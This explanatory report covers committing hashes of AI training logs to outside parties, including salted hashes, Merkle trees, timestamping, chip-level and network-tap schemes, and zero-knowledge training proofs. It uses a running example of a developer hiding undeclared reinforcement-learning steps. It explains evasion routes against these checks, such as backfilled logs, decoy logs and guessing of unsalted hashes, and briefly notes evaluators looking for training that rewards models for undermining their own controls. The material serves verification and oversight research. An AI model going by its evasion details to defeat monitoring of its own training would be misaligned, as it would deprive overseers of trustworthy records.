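# Committing AI training logs to outside parties while a run is under way

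## Training records, backfilling and hash commitments

Committing training logs while a run is under way makes it possible to detect later changes to them. At intervals during training, the developer computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, settings and saved models and sends it, without the files, to an outside party that records when it arrived. Months later, an inspector can ask for the files and check them against the fingerprint. If the developer has changed a file since then, it will not match. The technique grew out of work in the early 1990s on dating digital documents. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) applied it to machine learning, and later proposals include *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026).

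### What a training run records

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. Berghoff writes one step as a function T that takes the current weights and a batch of data and returns new weights, so that a whole run is a chain:

w₀ → w₁ = T(w₀, D₀) → w₂ = T(w₁, D₁) → … → wₖ

T also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and on random seeds, the starting values for any pseudo-random choices. The algorithm that calculates the change in the weights is called the optimizer, so each step is called an "optimizer step".

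For most of a language model's training, the batches are text, and the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how bad the predictions are, and it falls as training goes on. This report counts these steps as supervised training because the text supplies the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores each one, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. A log from a reinforcement-learning stage therefore includes these scores, called rewards, at each step, while an ordinary supervised log does not.

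Software logs these numbers during the run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the loss, the gradient norm (the size of the weight changes computed from the data), the scale of the rewards and memory use, among other things. Its sample logger adds one line per step to a plain text file. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) adds the configuration, dataset versions, exact code version and random seeds to the list. A developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer's state, so that training can resume after a crash. The training record consists of the metrics, configuration, data order, code version and checkpoints.

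Open projects show how detailed such a record can be. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated a middle stage in the training of OLMo 2, an open language model. The stage ran for 23,852 updates, with a checkpoint every 1,000, and a fixed seed set the order of the data. The logs covered each update in enough detail to confirm that the learning rate was exactly zero for the last 11. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 full training states, the data order, the code and the configuration of every run, and anyone can restart training from any of those states. Commercial developers have uses for the same kinds of file, but outsiders seldom see them.

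### Why the developer's own copy is weak evidence

Backfilling means writing or altering a record after the event and presenting it as made at the time. Paper records make this somewhat harder. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes the laboratory notebook, which has numbered, sewn-in pages, no blank leaves and perhaps a notary's stamp at intervals. Tampering with it risks leaving visible marks, and a second person has seen the pages. A digital file has neither safeguard. Its owner can change it without leaving a trace on the disk, and changing its date stamp is trivial, as Bruce Schneier notes in a textbook chapter on O'Reilly's website.

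Researchers disagree about how far training logs can be trusted. *Position* (2026), a paper on checking machine-learning research, proposes that authors submit their training logs with their manuscripts, so that reviewers can see that the reported numbers come from real runs. Most laboratories already keep such logs, so the burden would be small. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, object that the usual logging tools, such as Weights & Biases and MLflow, let the author choose what to log, which runs to share and whether to edit the file first. To illustrate the problem, they present two invented tables of text-classification results and ask the reader to pick the genuine one.

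A full training record is much harder to invent than a table of a few rows, because thousands of logged values have to agree with one another and with the checkpoints. But the developer has real logs from other runs to copy from, the software that produced them, and time to work before an inspector arrives.

### Hashes, salts and trees

One remedy for backfilling is to give an outside party a copy of every record on the day it is created. Haber and Stornetta called this a "digital safety-deposit box" and listed four problems with it: the outside party can read the documents, transfer and storage grow with the documents' size, the copy may be lost or corrupted, and nothing stops the outside party from colluding with the client over the date. Privacy and size are severe problems for AI training. The files are trade secrets, and the weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes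 at two bytes each, not counting the optimizer state.

A hash function removes both difficulties. The function h: {0,1}* → {0,1}ˡ turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. It is quick to compute, and nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is one log line or a whole checkpoint, and finding a collision by trial and error would take on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts. Sending the hash therefore commits the sender to that exact file without sharing it.

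Short or predictable files need one more precaution. Suppose a configuration file matches a known template except for one setting, which is either "supervised" or "reinforcement". Anyone who has the file's hash can hash both versions and see which one matches. Berghoff remarks that the intermediate hashes in his scheme leak nothing about the training data, which is fair for large and unpredictable data but not for a file like this one. The developer can prevent this leak by hashing the record r together with a salt, a long random value s. The commitment is then c = H(s, r). To open it, the developer reveals s and r, and the other party recomputes the hash and checks that it equals c. Using a new salt each time also hides repetition, since two identical files would otherwise produce identical hashes.

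A training run produces far too many records to commit to one at a time. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines any number of hashes into one. The developer hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root.

Four records, each represented by a two-digit number, are enough to show the procedure. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function, T(a, b), which gives the last two digits of 7a + 3b.

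| Record | Number | Salt | 7 × salt + 3 × record | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | 41 | 23 | 284 | 84 |
| Configuration and code version | 12 | 65 | 491 | 91 |
| Data order | 77 | 35 | 476 | 76 |
| Checkpoint | 58 | 53 | 545 | 45 |

The upper pair gives 7 × 84 + 3 × 91 = 861, which reduces to 61. The lower pair gives 7 × 76 + 3 × 45 = 667, which reduces to 67. Combining these results gives 7 × 61 + 3 × 67 = 628, so the root is 28, the only number the developer sends out.

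Later an auditor asks to see the configuration. The developer hands over the record (12), its salt (65) and the two other values needed to compute the root, 84 and 67. The auditor computes 91 from the record and salt, 61 from 84 and 91, and 28 from 61 and 67, which matches the committed root. The metrics, the data order and the checkpoint stay private. If the developer had swapped in a different configuration (14) and kept the salt, the leaf would be 97, the next value 79 and the root 54, which would not match.

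The toy function fails if the developer can choose a new salt. With salt 7, record 14 gives 7 × 7 + 3 × 14 = 91, the same leaf as before, so the forgery passes. The whole scheme depends on collision resistance, which rules this out in a real hash function.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) pointed out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that opening one record among N takes about log₂ N extra hashes. For 10,000 log lines that is 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The auditor also needs to know at each level whether the supplied hash goes on the left or the right.

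### Dating a commitment

If a commitment stays on the developer's own computer, the developer can change the records and compute a new commitment at any time. Someone else therefore has to establish when the original commitment existed.

One way is to get a signed receipt from a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the internet standard for this. The client sends the authority a hash of the document, but not the document itself. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the whole with a key that it uses for nothing else, and returns it. Under the standard, the authority must not identify the client in the receipt, so a developer that wants the receipt tied to a particular run has to write its name and the run's number into the record before hashing.

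A dishonest authority can sign a receipt with any date it likes. Adams and colleagues also warn that if someone steals the authority's key, nobody can trust any receipt signed with it, including old ones, unless other evidence separates the genuine from the forged. They suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of all its receipts, or that clients obtain receipts from two authorities.

Haber and Stornetta wanted a method that would work even if the service was dishonest. In their linking scheme, the receipt for the nth request contains the request number, the time, the client's identity and hash, the details of the previous request, and a hash of that request's own linking information. Every receipt therefore depends on all those before it. To backdate a hash, the service would have to insert it ahead of receipts that other clients already hold, and a suspicious challenger can ask those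 clients to show their receipts. The service could then cheat only by fabricating a chain longer than the challenger is willing to check.

Publishing the chain makes that trick harder. Bayer and colleagues proposed merging many clients' hashes into one tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries would preserve on microfilm in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the 1991 ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*. The dates are only as precise as the gap between neighbouring entries, or between publications if the challenger trusts only those.

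Haber and Stornetta also suggested in the original paper that a company could hash every document it creates in a day, enter the hashes in a daily log and submit only the log for timestamping. This method fits a training run closely, and it would expose documents that were later changed or went missing. But they assumed that nobody could foresee which documents would matter, so a company would learn which ones were incriminating only after it was too late to alter them. A developer that knowingly breaks a rule can foresee which records would incriminate it and could falsify them before hashing them.

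Old timestamps can also fail if the cryptography behind them is broken. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms, so it is not known whether the signatures on existing receipts are at risk. The dating in a linked chain depends only on the hash function, not on signatures. Both signed and linked timestamps can be renewed with a stronger method before the old one breaks. The 1991 paper made an error about renewal, which Bayer and colleagues corrected. The client must stamp the document and the old receipt together, because a new stamp on the receipt alone is no longer reliable evidence once someone can find collisions in the old hash function. A developer would therefore have to keep its training files and hash them again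 when it renews a timestamp.

### The parties and a worked example

Shavit describes verification as involving a "Prover", who trains the model, and a "Verifier", who checks. It helps to split the verifier's work between a recipient and an auditor. The developer keeps the training record and the salts and computes the commitments. The recipient receives and dates the commitments, which requires no knowledge of AI and no access to secrets. The auditor later asks the developer to open particular records and checks them. One regulator could fill both roles, but a commercial timestamping service could serve equally well as the recipient.

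This report's running example is a rule that at most 5% of a model's optimizer steps may be reinforcement learning. Shavit lists the fraction of such steps among the properties a verifier could determine by monitoring training. A developer trains a model for 60 days at 10,000 steps a day, or 600,000 steps in all, so the rule allows 30,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or ten a day. From day 31 through day 36, it runs 60,000 reinforcement learning steps, 10% of the total, and declares none of them. It wants the record to show ordinary supervised training throughout.

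The scale is realistic. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including roughly five days for the final reinforcement-learning runs. The first stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens at about 8 million per batch, or nearly 700,000 steps. The steady pace is a simplification. Reinforcement-learning steps mostly come near the end of training, and they usually take longer than supervised ones because the model has to write its answers before they can be scored.

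If the developer has made no commitments, it can start rewriting its records on any day before the inspection. It has to change the recorded configuration for six days of training, replace 60,000 lines of metrics with a plausible loss curve and no rewards, and replace the prompts the model actually answered with a list of text batches. A short script could do this in minutes. The 60 checkpoints from those days are harder to deal with, because reinforcement learning produced their weights and training on the invented batches would not result in them.

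## Published proposals and possible recipients

Several researchers have published designs that would stop the developer in the 60-day example from rewriting its logs unnoticed. In these designs, an outsider gets hashes of the records early and a sample of the records is opened later, but the researchers disagree about who should compute the hashes. Because a developer can falsify a record before hashing it, all of the proposals below would also draw evidence from the hardware, either the chips or the cables between them.

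Most of the writers are considering agreements between rival governments and assume an opponent with the skills of a national intelligence service. A domestic regulator checking a company could probably use weaker safeguards.

### Hashes from the chips

Shavit's design hashes a model's weights while they are in the chips' memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the training software splits the weights into pieces, or shards, and puts one on each chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard to the developer's own storage and hashes it. The timing must be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before a copy. The firmware then either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a central server that the verifier trusts. If the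 firmware sends the hash, the chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it.

The developer also keeps a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. For each hash that a chip has logged, the developer gives the verifier hashes of the matching transcript. The developer reveals the files later, and only inside a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks the files against the hashes and re-executes selected stretches of training from one checkpoint to the next. Hardware noise makes exact matches rare, so the test allows a small difference. The verifier can then run further programs on the transcript, for instance to count the reinforcement-learning steps.

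Inspectors would visit a sample of the chips to read the stored hashes, check serial numbers and look for tampering. Shavit calculates that for a developer with 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end. Watching ten million chips around the world for runs of that size would take about 232 inspectors, if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

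In the running example, the chips would have logged shards of the weights that reinforcement learning produced between days 31 and 36. The developer would need a transcript that leads to those weights, but its invented record of supervised training does not lead to them. Shavit leaves open whether a developer with enough computing power could construct a false transcript that passes the checks.

The design also depends on security features that many chips already in use lack. Data centres use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell that work from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor.

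### A registry at the data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys dozens of mechanisms, rates how feasible each is, and estimates how long each would take to design and introduce. It does not settle on a single protocol. The mechanism closest to committing training logs is a "registry of training transcripts", in which a data centre's operator would keep the checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds needed to repeat each run. An auditor could later re-execute parts of a run in a data centre that both sides trust.

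| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Starting weights that a verifier can reproduce from a seed | High | Under 1 year |
| Proof that a transcript matches weights logged on chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Re-execution of parts of a run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Logging of weights by individual chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
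| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

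The registry's high rating applies to keeping the records, which is the easy part. The registry entry includes no schedule for sending hashes to an outsider, and without one an operator could fill in the records after the fact. Regular commitments would prevent this using existing technology. Checking whether the records are true would require the harder mechanisms.

The survey also covers hashes of finished models. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code, could hash a model's weights and code during an evaluation and again when the model is in use. If the hashes match, the evaluators tested the same model that customers use. An audit trail like a software version history could show how much a developer has changed a model since the evaluation. Combined with commitments made during training, these methods would let an auditor trace a model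 in use back to the run that produced it.

### Hashes from the network

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* contains the most direct statement of a developer's duty to commit its checkpoints. In this working paper, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, gives a sample treaty rule that would require developers to commit all checkpoints and their intermediate training data to at least one independent governing body without revealing them. Cankaya offers the rule only as an illustration, and most of the paper describes a way to collect evidence that does not rely on the developer's own hashing.

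The main instrument is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Taps would sit on every link into and out of a guarded group of servers. Each tap uses fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram. It hashes all passing data in small groups of packets, without distinguishing a checkpoint from a login session. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the developer and the verifier receive the same stream. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else.

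The tap doesn't timestamp the hashes, because a dishonest device could hide stolen information in the last digits of a timestamp. Instead, the developer and the verifier each record when every hash arrives. Keeping separate records also helps guard against a dishonest timestamping authority, since the two parties have opposing interests.

The developer stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest matching hashes to files. Later, the verifier challenges a random sample, and the developer feeds the matching data into an auditing environment inside its own data centre. This environment consists of at least three small clusters without outside connections. The developer trusts one cluster, the verifier another and an outside party the third. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-executes the computation and screens the result for rule violations.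 The environment releases a verdict only if the clusters agree. If data is missing or does not match its hash, the developer fails the challenge outright. If re-execution gives a different answer, this leads to an investigation, since a technical fault could be the cause.

Cankaya illustrates the system with a single request to a finished model, which involves little traffic. Training is harder to monitor because the chips constantly exchange large arrays of numbers. The taps would have to surround a larger group of servers, perhaps the whole training cluster, or sample the cluster's very fast internal links. It is still uncertain whether sampling those links is practical. In the 60-day example, taps around the whole cluster would record the prompts that went in and any checkpoints that came out, but they could miss the model's answers if those never left the cluster. An auditor would still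 need re-execution to expose the false record.

Taps are ordinary equipment. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp traffic on its exchange network, under European financial rules that require timestamped evidence. But Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full speed with the minimal circuits this design needs. The working paper also does not settle where the verifier's end of the connection should be, or how to stop a developer from dropping hashes before they reach it.

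### Proofs while training continues

In the designs so far, the auditor's equipment must process the developer's secret files at some point. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes avoiding this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an auditor verify, without seeing the secret data, that a computation on it followed certain rules.

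Before training begins, the developer publishes one hash on a public ledger:

h = H( H(specification) ∥ R(w₀) ∥ R(dataset) ∥ H(rules) )

Here R is a Merkle root, w₀ is the starting weights, and ∥ means joining values end to end. The specification describes a complete training step and stays secret. The rules are limits the developer promises to stay within, such as a maximum amount of computation.

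On its own, h is only a statement of intent. The auditor therefore picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof. The developer cannot prepare for the proof because it publishes h before learning which items it must use.

During training, the developer's chips compute Merkle roots of six arrays of intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step, and link the roots into a chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include the taps because a developer could otherwise produce consistent commitments for a computation that never took place.

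The auditor can then challenge any step, during the run or afterwards. The developer repeats the step and proves that a random selection of values in one array agrees with the committed roots and with the specification. If 1% of the values in the array are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random draws all miss them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. That figure applies only to the step under challenge. In the running example, one step in ten is undeclared reinforcement learning, so the auditor would have to challenge several steps to have a good chance of finding one of these.

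The committed rules offer a more direct check. Each step proof carries a running total and shows that the total is still within its limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues work this out for the amount of computation and note that a count of steps under each training method would work the same way. For the 5% rule, such a counter would be

C(t) = C(t − 1) + r(t), with C(t) ≤ 30,000

where r(t) is 1 if step t is reinforcement learning and 0 otherwise. The developer in the example would reach 30,000 at the end of day 33 and could not produce a valid proof for the first step of day 34. An auditor would learn of the violation while it was happening, and would not need to open a single file.

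So far, the design covers only the first long stage of training on text, and only for models that use all their weights for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning among thirteen open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They consider the riskiest problem to be producing zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation (the calculation that determines how each weight should change) at more than a trivial scale. If they hit a fundamental obstacle there, they would have to rethink the protocol.

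| Proposal | Hashed material | Timing and source of the hashes | Recipient | Later opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Shards of the weights; training transcripts | Chip firmware at random moments; developer for the transcripts | Chip memory or a central server; the verifier | Transcript, inside a trusted cluster |
| Scher and Thiergart | Weight shards, as an optional addition to a registry of transcripts | Individual chips, occasionally | No particular recipient | Parts of the run, in a data centre both sides trust |
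| Cankaya | Network traffic; under the sample rule, all checkpoints and intermediate training data | Taps, continuously; developer for the checkpoints | The verifier and the developer; an independent governing body | Random samples, in an auditing environment at the developer's site |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Specification, data, starting weights and rules; intermediate results; network traffic | Developer before the run and at every step; taps during the run | Public ledger | Proofs about selected steps; the files stay secret |

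A developer can hash its own logs without any of this hardware, and needs only someone to receive the hashes. Shavit suggests that responsible companies voluntarily publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs and help one another check them. This would give the industry practice at this kind of checking, though it would not show that a company had trained no other models in secret.

### Regulators as recipients

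A regulator would be the most useful recipient under a binding rule, because it could require exactly one commitment per interval and act when one failed to arrive. Current law seems to require much less.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will, so the notice can fall due during a run. In the United States, a 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues observe that both regimes rely on the developer's own report. They mention no duty to send hashes in either regime, though they had good reason to mention one because their own design relies on such hashes.

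A notice about total computation would not help with the example, because the developer could truthfully report its 600,000 steps and still conceal that a tenth of them were reinforcement learning.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. A developer could meet such duties without giving anyone a running record of its training. A state regulator that wanted regular commitments to training logs would probably need a new rule or a developer willing to make them.

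### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have been working inside two leading AI companies since autumn 2026. They are plausible recipients because they already have a relationship with the developer and some knowledge of its systems. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues for this arrangement. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Training records that an auditor first sees at the end have the same limitation.

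Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. This gives them a close view of the work, but commitments stored only on Anthropic's equipment would have the same weakness as the developer's own log. To avoid this, METR would have to send the hashes to its own computer or to a timestamping service.

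Confidentiality is another difficulty. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of what it cannot share publicly for commercial reasons. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

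Salted hashes would fit this arrangement well. METR could publish the hash of a file whose contents it may not discuss, and a regulator with the power to see the file could check it against the hash years later. A public series of hashes could still reveal when a training run started and how long it lasted, so Anthropic might object to publishing the hashes immediately. METR could instead keep the series private and publish a single Merkle root covering a longer period.

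OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors on 16 November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. None of these headings refers to dated training records. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

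Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to what a recipient would need. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will spend four months there assessing models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment". One of their questions is whether training rewards a model for undermining its own alignment or the controls on it. A 60-day run could begin and end during their stay, and commitments to its logs would let them show later that they had studied the original ones. They also have the right to explain the limits of their access publicly, so they could probably say whether OpenAI had provided such commitments.

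Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training. Even if those 42 days began on the first day of the example run, they would end 18 days before the run did. Because these pilots are temporary, a rule that relied on evaluators to receive the hashes would need longer contracts or a successor to take over the list.

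Both companies' announcements concern access to people, tools and models. They do not describe the evaluators as receiving hashes, although the arrangements do not seem to prevent this. An evaluator with broad access could ask for the day's Merkle root.

### Timestamping services, public logs and treaty bodies

Commercial timestamping services can receive commitments now, without any agreement with the AI industry. But a service that receives a hash cannot tell that it belongs to a training run or that yesterday's hash is missing. A developer could also timestamp two versions of its records, one true and one false, and later show only the receipts for the false one. To prevent this, someone else has to know in advance which series of receipts belongs to the run.

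A public log makes the series visible to everyone. Liu and Sharma have opened a website where developers can post certificates of their training runs and compare results on leaderboards. They built it to make machine-learning research more reproducible. The largest model they trained in their tests had about two billion parameters. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that a customer has outsourced, puts Merkle commitments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A random draw selects the intervals to check only after the provider has finished training and posted its commitments. A committee does the checking, and the scheme relies on a majority of its members being honest. The scheme does not keep the data private in a dispute, which would make it unsuitable for a commercial developer's secret files. The ledger could still hold the hashes while another auditor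 opened the files in private.

States would have to agree on a treaty before a treaty body could exist. The body might have the authority to collect commitments from developers in several countries, which no national regulator has. Cankaya's sample rule assumes a body of this kind. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the technical means of verification must exist before negotiations begin. They cite as a warning the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and still has no system for verifying compliance.

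## What a commitment made during training proves

Suppose a regulator received a commitment at the end of day 31 of the 60-day run, and a year later asks the developer to open it. The developer hands over a metrics file and a salt, and their hash equals the commitment. The regulator can then argue as follows:

1. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.
2. The commitment arrived on day 31, and the recipient recorded that date honestly.
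3. The file and salt that the developer has produced hash to that commitment.
4. Therefore this exact file existed by the end of day 31.

The first premise is an assumption about mathematics. Buldas, Laud and colleagues give the underlying inference as a rough rule in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*: if someone knows both X and its hash H(X) at a certain moment, somebody used X to compute H(X) before then. They add that nobody had proved suitable hash functions exist. Cryptographers trust SHA-256 because years of attempts to break it have failed.

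Whether the second premise holds depends on who receives the commitment. Haber and Stornetta designed their linked receipts so that clients would not have to trust the timestamping service, but *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (Just, 1998) describes how a client and the service can together backdate a receipt in that scheme. A regulator has less reason to collude with a developer than a company the developer pays does. Good receipts also protect an honest developer, who may later have to show that a commitment arrived. Buldas and colleagues advise clients to check each receipt immediately, while the service's signature on it still counts as evidence.

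The third premise concerns exact bytes. If the developer opens the metrics file in another program and saves it with the losses rounded to three decimals, the hash changes completely. A mismatch therefore proves that this is not the committed file, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard for long-term evidence (RFC 4998; Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), warns that a timestamp on an encrypted file may prove nothing about the readable version, because someone may be able to choose a different key that turns the same encrypted file into different contents. A developer that encrypts its checkpoints should therefore commit to the unencrypted versions.

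The conclusion is only that the file existed. If the developer writes a false log on day 31 and commits it that evening, all three premises hold, and they prove that the false log existed on day 31. To conclude that the log is true, the regulator would also need the premise that the developer recorded the training honestly at the time. In an example from Berghoff that bears directly on the 5% rule, a developer states a false number of training steps between two checkpoints. The false number can be hashed just as the true one can, and only re-running that stretch of training would expose it.

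Even so, with the commitment, a dishonest developer has to settle on every false number by the evening of day 31, before it knows how the rest of the run will go. It can no longer wait to write the false log until it learns what the inspector intends to check. Shavit points out that a verifier could exploit this by keeping some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

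### Binding and hiding

A salted commitment C = H(s, r), made from a salt s and a record r, should be binding, meaning that the developer cannot later show the auditor a different record that matches C, and hiding, meaning that people who see C cannot learn the developer's record from it.

A commitment is binding if the developer cannot open it in two ways. To open it a second way, the developer would need another pair, s′ and r′, with H(s′, r′) = C. The two pairs would be different inputs with the same hash, which the first premise rules out. This holds even though the developer chooses the salt.

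The inputs need a fixed format, however. Suppose the developer writes the salt followed by the record and hashes the result. Salt 8841 followed by a loss of 2.3170 gives the string 88412.3170. Salt 884 followed by a loss of 12.3170 gives the same string, so the developer could later claim either loss without breaking the hash function. A salt of fixed length prevents this, because everyone then knows where the record begins.

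A commitment is hiding if C gives no useful information about r to someone who does not know s. Collision resistance does not guarantee hiding. For example, appending the last character of the input to a good hash function's output leaves collisions as hard to find as before, but leaks part of the record. Hiding depends on the stronger assumption that the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the salt, which cryptographers also believe of SHA-256.

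With a salt of 256 random bits, a guesser would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts for each possible record. The protection disappears if the salt is short or leaks. It also fails if the developer reuses a salt across records, because opening one reveals the salt for the others.

### Guessing a logged loss

Training metrics are especially easy to guess. A loss between 0 and 10, logged to four decimals, has 100,001 possible values. A computer that tries a million hashes a second, which is slow by current standards, can hash all of them in a tenth of a second. The resulting table takes 3.2 megabytes. If the developer sent an unsalted hash of each day's final loss, the recipient could look up each loss as soon as its hash arrived.

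Adding more fields to the log line adds little protection against guessing. If each line also contains the step number, the guesser needs a new table for each step, or 60 billion hashes for the run's 600,000 steps. This takes one minute at a billion hashes a second, and a single graphics card can go faster. Adding a gradient norm with as many possible values as the loss gives ten billion combinations per line, but both numbers tend to change little between steps. If they usually stay within 0.05 of their previous values, each has only about 1,000 candidates, which gives a million pairs per line and about ten minutes of work for the whole run.

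If the log lines contain unsalted losses, opening one line of a Merkle tree lets an auditor work out three others, even though the developer sends out only the root. To open a line, the developer has to reveal the hash of the line next to it, then the hash that combines the next two lines, and so on up the tree. The auditor can look up the first hash in the table at once. To find the next two lines, the auditor has to test about ten billion possible pairs of losses, which takes ten seconds.

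Each line therefore needs its own salt. So does each training example, because someone may already have a copy of its text. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) build a tree over a dataset by hashing each example together with its label and information about its source, but their formula includes no salt. When the trainer reveals a path through the tree, a publisher who has the text of a neighbouring example and can reconstruct its other fields could confirm that the text is in the dataset. The paper also offers a private mode, which replaces the revealed path with a zero-knowledge proof.

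### Latest and earliest dates

A receipt from the end of day 31 shows that the record existed by then, but not when it was created, which could have been an hour or two years earlier.

In the running example, the developer could use this to prepare a decoy. Several months before the run, it trains a similar model for 60,000 supervised steps and saves the logs. On days 31 to 36, during the reinforcement learning, it submits commitments to the old logs as though they came from the current run. The numbers look real because they come from real training. Haber and Stornetta wanted to rule out both forward-dating of this kind and backdating, but a receipt on its own prevents only backdating.

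Buldas and colleagues describe how to establish the earliest and latest possible dates for a digital signature. The signer generates a nonce, a long random value that nobody has used before, and has it timestamped. The signer then adds that timestamp to the document, signs the document and has the signature timestamped too. The signing must have taken place between the two timestamps.

A training run can use a random value that someone else publishes at a known time. Nobody could have predicted the value, so a file that contains it cannot have been finished before then. The value could come from the recipient of the commitment or from a public source that issues one at fixed times. A public source is safer if the auditor has doubts about the recipient, because a dishonest recipient could tell the developer the value in advance.

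Adding the public value to a log file proves little, since the developer could paste today's number at the top of an old log. The training itself has to depend on the value. One easy way to do this is to let the value decide the order of the data. Suppose a developer has four batches of text, numbered 12, 27, 33 and 40. It combines the public value with each batch number using the toy function from earlier, which gives the last two digits of 7a + 3b, and trains on the batches in ascending order of the results.

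| Batch | Result if the public value is 83 | Result if the public value is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17 | 66 |
| 27 | 62 | 11 |
| 33 | 80 | 29 |
| 40 | 01 | 50 |

Anyone who knows the public value and the batch numbers can work out the required order. For example, a public value of 83 gives the order 40, 12, 27, 33, while 90 gives 27, 33, 40, 12.

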